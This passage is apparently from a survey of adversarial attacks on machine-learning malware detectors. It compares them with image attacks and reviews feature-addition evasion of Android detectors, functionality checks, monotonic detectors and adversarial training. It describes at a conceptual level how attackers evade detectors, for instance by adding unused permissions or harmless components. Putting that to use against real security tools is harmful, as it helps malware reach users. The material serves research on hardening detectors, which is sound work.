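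Attackers still have reason to avoid needless changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues note may make a program more suspicious and increase the risk of errors. But an Lp norm on the feature vector is a poor measure of either effect. In the example above, removing $a$ changes one feature and breaks the program, while adding $c$, $d$ and $e$ changes three and leaves it working. The L-infinity norm is 1 for any change to a list of yes-or-no answers, so it cannot distinguish one change from another.

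It is often unclear which changes to a program are small. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a program that calls WriteFile, a Windows function that writes data to a file, would be changed less by calling ReadFile instead, which does something different with the same kind of object, or RegSetValueEx, which also writes data, but to the Windows registry, a database of settings. Function calls have no natural order like the one that lets an attacker choose a slightly darker brown when changing a colour.

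Files also differ in length, from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, so programs cannot always be subtracted from one another as pictures can. Even a byte-by-byte comparison can mislead, because inserting one byte near the beginning of a file moves every later byte by one place, and the two versions may then differ almost everywhere. The same thing happened when the striped picture shifted by one pixel.

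In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) trace the use of Lp norms to attacks on images, where the aim was a change people could not see. They report a debate about whether the norms are meaningful for other kinds of data, but still use the norms because the published attacks do.

Measuring an attack by a norm, such as the number of features it changes, can make a malware detector look safer than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues studied Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Sec-SVM seems more robust by that measure. But when they compared overall statistics of the altered apps, they found little difference between those made to evade Sec-SVM and those made to evade the original DREBIN. They conclude that a norm overestimates the protection.

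Gimenez and colleagues replace the norm with a relation between programs. They write $P \preceq_M P'$ if an attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using a set $M$ of available transformations. They draw the image case as a small ball around an image, and the malware case as a set of programs that behave the same way but can extend far from the original.

Unlike a pixel budget, the relation may not be symmetric. If one picture is within 8 brightness steps of another, the reverse is also true. But an attacker may be able to turn $P$ into $P'$ and not $P'$ back into $P$, for example because adding something is easier than removing it.

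Small changes to a picture can add up until its correct label changes, so the total change to its pixels needs a limit. Changes that preserve a program's behaviour need no such limit, because however many are made, the final version still does exactly what the original did.

### People who inspect programs

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) states that an image perturbation only has to be imperceptible, whereas a change to malware must leave the program able to run and do its work. This is right about malware but too simple about images, since many image attacks are plainly visible and still leave the image's true label unchanged. People also play a part in detecting malware, though the contrast could suggest otherwise.

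The plausibility constraint accounts for the analysts whom security companies employ to examine suspicious files. Participants in experiments on image perturbations often compared a picture with its original or judged it at a glance. An analyst seldom has the original program, but can spend a long time on the altered one and use software to take it apart. In the terms used for images, the altered program has to be unsuspicious, but it doesn't need to be indistinguishable from the original.

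Pierazzi and colleagues note that antivirus companies often classify a program as malicious merely because its developer has obscured the code. Obscuring the code to evade one check may therefore cause the program to fail another.

An analyst matters only if the file reaches one. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. When its models were uncertain about a page, the company sent it to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, made with fairly simple image edits instead of optimised perturbations. The researchers looked only at uncertain cases, so the figures don't cover pages that the models confidently accepted and no analyst saw.

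How much plausibility matters therefore depends on how the detector is used. If a scanner on someone's phone makes the decision alone, nobody reads the code before the app runs, so an altered program only has to work and evade the scanner. If a company reviews uncertain files by hand, the program also has to look plausible to the reviewer.

### Programs drawn as pictures

Some malware detectors seem to bring back the conditions of image classification, because they turn each program into a picture. Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection*, explain the usual method:

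1. Read the program file as a sequence of bytes, each of which is a number from 0 to 255.
2. Treat each number as the brightness of a grey pixel, with 0 for black and 255 for white.
3. Arrange the pixels in rows of a chosen width. The length of the file then determines the height of the picture.

A convolutional network classifies the resulting image as it would a photograph. The method can work because malware from the same family often produces similar textures.

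Representing a malware file as an image removes most of the inverse feature-mapping problem. If the image has not been resized, each pixel corresponds to one byte, so anyone can convert the image back into a file. An attacker can also use any white-box attack designed for photographs. If imperceptibility were the right criterion, changing each pixel by one brightness step would be an ideal attack.

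*Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (Park, Khan and Yener, 2019) uses two pixels to show that a change too small to see in an image can alter what a program does. The pixels have brightness values of 137 and 200. In a program, these two bytes are an instruction to copy the contents of one register, `ecx`, into another, `eax`. Registers are small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. If the second pixel changes from 200 to 201, the instruction copies `ecx` into itself, which has no effect.

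A one-step change is the smallest an 8-bit picture allows, and nobody would see it. But `eax` now holds whatever it held before, and any later instruction that relies on the copied value will go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues note that other single-byte changes can produce an instruction that does not exist, and the program may then crash. Some bytes are less critical, but the picture does not show which ones.

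*COPYCAT* (2019) draws the same conclusion about five standard image attacks. It warns that their perturbations may corrupt the program's code, so the altered file may not run. Even if the image fools the network, it is not an adversarial example of malware unless the program still works.

Programs that do the same thing can also produce visibly different pictures. Compiling the same source code with two different settings, for example, may produce files with very different bytes. An invisible change to the picture is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve what the program does.

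Despite this, researchers still describe malware attacks in the language of image attacks. Park and colleagues require an altered program to run and keep its function, but they also limit its L2 distance from the original. Benkraouda and colleagues say that adversarial malware must preserve its function and also meet the usual demands for imperceptible and minimal changes. Gimenez and colleagues have the better argument, because the picture exists only inside the detector and no victim ever sees it. Benkraouda and colleagues themselves identify the real test as whether the code still executes as intended, not whether a person recognises anything.

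### Images and malware compared

The table compares the usual rules for image attacks with the constraints on malware. The image entries cover only attacks with a limit on pixel changes, because visible stickers and patches follow other rules.

| | Images | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| What must be preserved | What the picture shows | The program's ability to run and do its work |
| Who judges it | People in principle, but usually a pixel budget in their place | A computer that runs the program, and sometimes an analyst who inspects it |
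| Allowed edits | Any pixel, to any whole number from 0 to 255 within the budget | Only edits that leave a working program, with additions often easier than removals |
| Measure of size | An Lp norm with a fixed limit | No agreed measure, and at most a soft constraint |
| Use of gradients | They show how to change each pixel | They can show which features to change, but not how to build a working program that has them |

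## Attacks, defences and evaluation when the input is a program

Early attacks on neural malware detectors used methods from image attacks and altered only the feature vector. Later attacks altered real programs, which raised the question of how to check that the programs still worked.

### Two attacks on Android malware detectors

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted the saliency-map attack to DREBIN's yes-or-no features. They knew of no public neural detector that used such features, so they trained their own on more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. The detector reached 97% accuracy, missing 7.6% of the malware and flagging 2% of the harmless apps as malicious.

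The attack could add features but not remove them. It could add only a limited number, much like an L0 budget for pixels, and only in the manifest, a file that declares such things as the permissions the app requests. Within these limits, the attack made the network label up to 85% of the malicious apps as harmless.

The restriction to manifest additions is meant to keep the app working, since an extra declaration should not interfere with its code. Capping the number of additions does not help with this, because a hundred unused declarations are as harmless to the code as one. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that such a cap matters little when the attacker alters real objects. They also point out that a scanner could find and discard permissions an app never uses, which would undo the attack. The 85% figure shows that the network relied on features anyone can add. Because it counts altered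 vectors, it does not show how many altered apps would run, or would still evade the detector after such a scan.

Pierazzi and colleagues altered the apps themselves, using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their attack adds components taken from harmless apps, which also bring side-effect features. It evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that forces an attacker to change more features. They produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes on average for each, so forcing an attacker to make more changes is a weak defence against an automated attack this fast.

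The two experiments used different apps and different kinds of classifier, so their success rates are not comparable. The later one answered the objection that an altered vector may not correspond to any program, but it left more doubt about whether the altered apps still did everything the originals did.

### Whether the altered program still works

An attack on a program $z$ succeeds only if two things hold for the altered program $T(z)$:

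$$C(\varphi(T(z))) = \text{harmless} \quad \text{and} \quad T(z) \text{ still does its work}$$

Suppose an attack gets 90 of 100 malicious apps past a detector, but only 40 of the 100 altered apps still work. Then between 30 and 40 apps both evade the detector and still work, so the true success rate is between 30% and 40%. Breaking a program can help it evade the detector, as removing feature $a$ did in the five-feature example from the previous section.

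No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike. For example, one program might print 0, while another first runs some program $Q$ with its output hidden and then prints 0. These two behave alike exactly when $Q$ eventually finishes. A method that could compare any two programs could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This does not rule out proofs for particular pairs of programs. An attacker can also restrict the attack to edits designed to preserve behaviour. But software that makes such edits can have bugs, so researchers still need to test the results.

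*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how ten earlier attacks on Android detectors had been tested. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest, with an example of what each can miss.

| Check | Attacks that used it, out of 10 | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The altered app can be packaged | 10 | It does not install |
| It installs | 8 | It crashes when opened |
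| It opens and runs | 7 | Its malicious part no longer works |
| It writes the expected log messages | 4 | A failure in something it does without logging |
| Its recorded function calls match the original's | 0 | A difference that the test never triggered |

Opening an app is a particularly weak test for malware, which often works without showing anything on the screen. Some researchers used a tool that taps the screen at random, but this reaches only a small part of an app's code. Scano and colleagues conclude that the published success rates are considerably too high.

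They also rated each attack low, medium or high on the share of altered apps that keep their intended behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack got "low". The five attacks rated "high" for keeping behaviour intact all got "low" for effectiveness against different detectors, which suggests that attacks that change more of an app are also more likely to break it.

These ratings deserve some caution because Scano and colleagues were introducing their own attack, the only one in the comparison they rated "high" on both counts. They also gave a "high" rating for working apps to two of the earlier attacks that had been checked only for packaging and whose code is not public. The record of which checks each team ran is firmer evidence, and it is enough to show that the published rates do not establish how many altered apps still worked.

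### When no working variant evades the detector

An attack may also fail because there is nothing for it to find. *Phantomware*, from October 2026, defines $V(z)$ as the set of all variants of a malicious program $z$ that keep its function. The variants that also evade the detector form a smaller set:

$$E(z) = \{\, z' \in V(z) : C(\varphi(z')) = \text{harmless} \,\}$$

Since every variant has to work, the detector may label all of them malicious, which leaves $E(z)$ empty, as in the five-feature example.

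The argument shows only that a detector could have this property, without identifying a real one that does. A detector that labels every program malicious has it trivially but is unusable. The important question is whether $E(z)$ can be empty for most malware when the detector also lets harmless programs through.

*Phantomware* adds that even if $E(z)$ is not empty, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every combination of program, detector and attack. This worst-case result does not mean that attacks usually take long, and those by Pierazzi and colleagues took minutes.

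The inevitability theorems for images are almost the opposite result. Under certain assumptions about how images are distributed, every classifier has errors close to most images. The proofs rely on the fact that a small change to an image in any direction gives another image. A small change to a program's feature vector may give a vector that no program has, so the proofs do not apply to $V(z)$.

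This does not make programs safer than pictures in general. $V(z)$ does not limit the size of a change, so it includes working programs very different from the original, whereas an image budget excludes pictures far from the original. For real photographs and real malware, both questions remain open. Photographs do not seem to be spread out enough for the theorems to apply, and nobody can list every working variant of a program. If an attack finds nothing, $E(z)$ may be empty or the attack may be poor. To rule out evasion, a defender needs a proof that covers all variants at once.

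### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Such a proof is possible against an attacker who can only add features. If a detector is monotonic, meaning its score never falls when a feature is added, no addition can change its verdict from "malicious" to "harmless".

The five-feature detector was not monotonic, because it gave $c$ and $d$ negative weights:

$$s = 2a + 1.5b - c - 0.8d + 0.6e - 2$$

With the negative weights set to zero, the score becomes

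$$s' = 2a + 1.5b + 0.6e - 2$$

| Program | Vector $(a, b, c, d, e)$ | Original score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, unaltered | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same program with $c$, $d$ and $e$ added | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| A harmless program | (1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | −1.2 | 0.6 |

The original detector caught the altered program only because of the side effect on $e$. The monotonic detector's score cannot fall below 1.5, whatever side effects the additions have.

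In the last row, the monotonic detector raises a false alarm on a harmless program because $c$ and $d$ can no longer lower the score. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.7 would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would then miss a malicious program with only $a$ and $e$, which also scores 0.6. No monotonic detector can label both programs correctly, because the harmless one has every feature of the malicious one and two more.

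*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) applied the idea to a network of the kind Grosse and colleagues had attacked. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any unit's output, and so cannot lower the final score. The attack fooled the ordinary network on 96.7% of malicious apps and the restricted one on none. Both networks missed 6.29% of the unaltered malware, but the restriction raised the false alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.75%.

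He also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them. The best network trained this way did worse than the restricted one on every measure, possibly because a later layer can multiply a small negative weight by a large positive one.

Gimenez and colleagues proved a more general result in August 2025. Recall that $P \preceq_M P'$ means an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with the transformations in $M$. With $f$ for the detector's score, the proof has two steps:

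$$P \preceq_M P' \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(P) \leq \varphi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\varphi(P)) \leq f(\varphi(P'))$$

The first step requires features that the attacker can only raise, and the second requires a monotonic score. Many common features, such as proportions, fail the first requirement. If 10 of a program's 100 text strings are suspicious, adding 100 ordinary strings lowers the suspicious share from 10% to 5%. A count of suspicious strings meets the requirement because it stays at 10.

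Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 Windows program features whose values are hard to lower without the source code. They compared detectors using these features with detectors using EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, and ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. The table shows the share of programs that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. It also shows the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious program above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

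| Features | Model | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic boosted decision trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER | Boosted decision trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotonic boosted decision trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

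With the 40 features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 points for the trees and 21 for the network. That is a large loss, especially as the ordinary network also resisted all eight attacks. It might still fail against a different attack, whereas the guarantee holds against any attack that can only raise the features. On EMBER, making the trees monotonic gave no protection, because attackers can lower many of its features. Most of the practical benefit seems to have come from the choice of features.

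Gimenez and colleagues also proved that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one with suitable features. The proof constructs those features from the robust detector's own scores, so it does not help to find such a detector. They therefore built ERDALT, a network that learns useful combinations of features from examples of attacks. For instance, replacing one function call with an equivalent one lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, but leaves their sum unchanged. ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER and resisted all the attacks on 96.0% of programs, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary network. Its robustness is not certified in practice, because an attacker may use a transformation that was missing from its 1,033 training examples.

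### Training on unrealistic examples

Adversarial training does not assume that attackers can only add features, but it needs many adversarial examples, and realistic ones are slow to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed AIMED, an attack that alters Windows malware and runs it in a sandbox to check that it still works. AIMED took 45.3 seconds per example. Projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds to alter a feature vector, but none of the resulting vectors satisfied even the basic constraints on real programs.

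They tested whether training on the examples that take little compute to generate would protect a model against the realistic attack. They also ran this test on text and on traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack. For text and botnet traffic, it covers one of three datasets each.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
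|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 75.35% to 76.83% | 95.24% |

The unrealistic examples worked perfectly for botnets, helped a little with text and did nothing for malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved the data. For botnets, the average cosine similarity between these directions was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most. For malware, it was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved programs much further. Making four times as many unrealistic malware examples did not help.

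The malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no useful gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore computed the gradient-based examples on a neural network, which may have made the examples less useful for training. But two methods that need no gradients did no better. One of them produced only vectors that obeyed the researchers' written rules about features, so following those rules was not enough to make the examples useful.

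### Training on changes a real program could make

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues limited the attack in adversarial training to changes that a working program could produce. Their detector, a component of a commercial antivirus product, reads sandbox reports of what a program did. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions. For 15 rounds, they alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it. They then trained a new attacker from scratch to look for remaining weaknesses.

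| Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 changes | Attack success, up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Training on feasible changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these budgets are generous. Unlike most robust image networks, the hardened detector lost no accuracy on unaltered inputs. The result agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that gradient-based examples were almost useless for training malware detectors.

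Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the reports rather than the programs. Running every altered program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years, while altering the reports took 45 hours. Defenders can do this because they need only reports that a real program could produce, whereas an attacker needs the program itself. The team confirmed on a few real programs that the changes were possible. But the malware came from only three families and ran without an internet connection, so the figures may not hold for malware in general.

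They also proved that a detector resists a given set of changes with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability $1 - p$. The trained attacker may not be the best possible one, so its failure rate is an upper bound on the detector's true robustness, just as measured robust accuracy is for images.

Repeated rounds of attack and retraining can matter as much as realism. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares one round with several, using random forests and one attack tool that makes functional changes to Windows programs.

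| Malware family | Evasion, ordinary training | Evasion, one round of retraining | Evasion, repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

After one round, the attacker could often evade the detector again, particularly with DCRat. The samples were small, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless programs per family before the researchers split them for training and testing. A rate of 1.89% probably represents one program out of 53. Jurečková and colleagues also used the same attack tool for training and testing, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would resist other attacks.

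### Image methods that carry over

The basic scheme of adversarial training also applies to malware. The attack used in training has to cover changes that real programs can undergo and, as with images, target the current model.

Gradients are still useful for choosing which features to change when the input is a program, as Grosse and colleagues showed with their version of the saliency-map attack. The warning about defences that only hide gradients also still applies. Kouzemtchenko trained a malware detector with defensive distillation, and it seemed to resist attack, but 95.3% of the adversarial examples he had made for the ordinary network also fooled the distilled one. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer between networks in this setting too.

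Small Lp budgets, and guarantees based on them, transfer poorly to programs. Gimenez and colleagues note that earlier certificates for malware detectors cover only small changes, but attackers can make larger ones. In the malware studies above, gradient-based changes to feature vectors were of little use even for training.

Monotonic detectors work on programs because an attacker often cannot remove a feature from a program. They are of little use for images, where an attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it.
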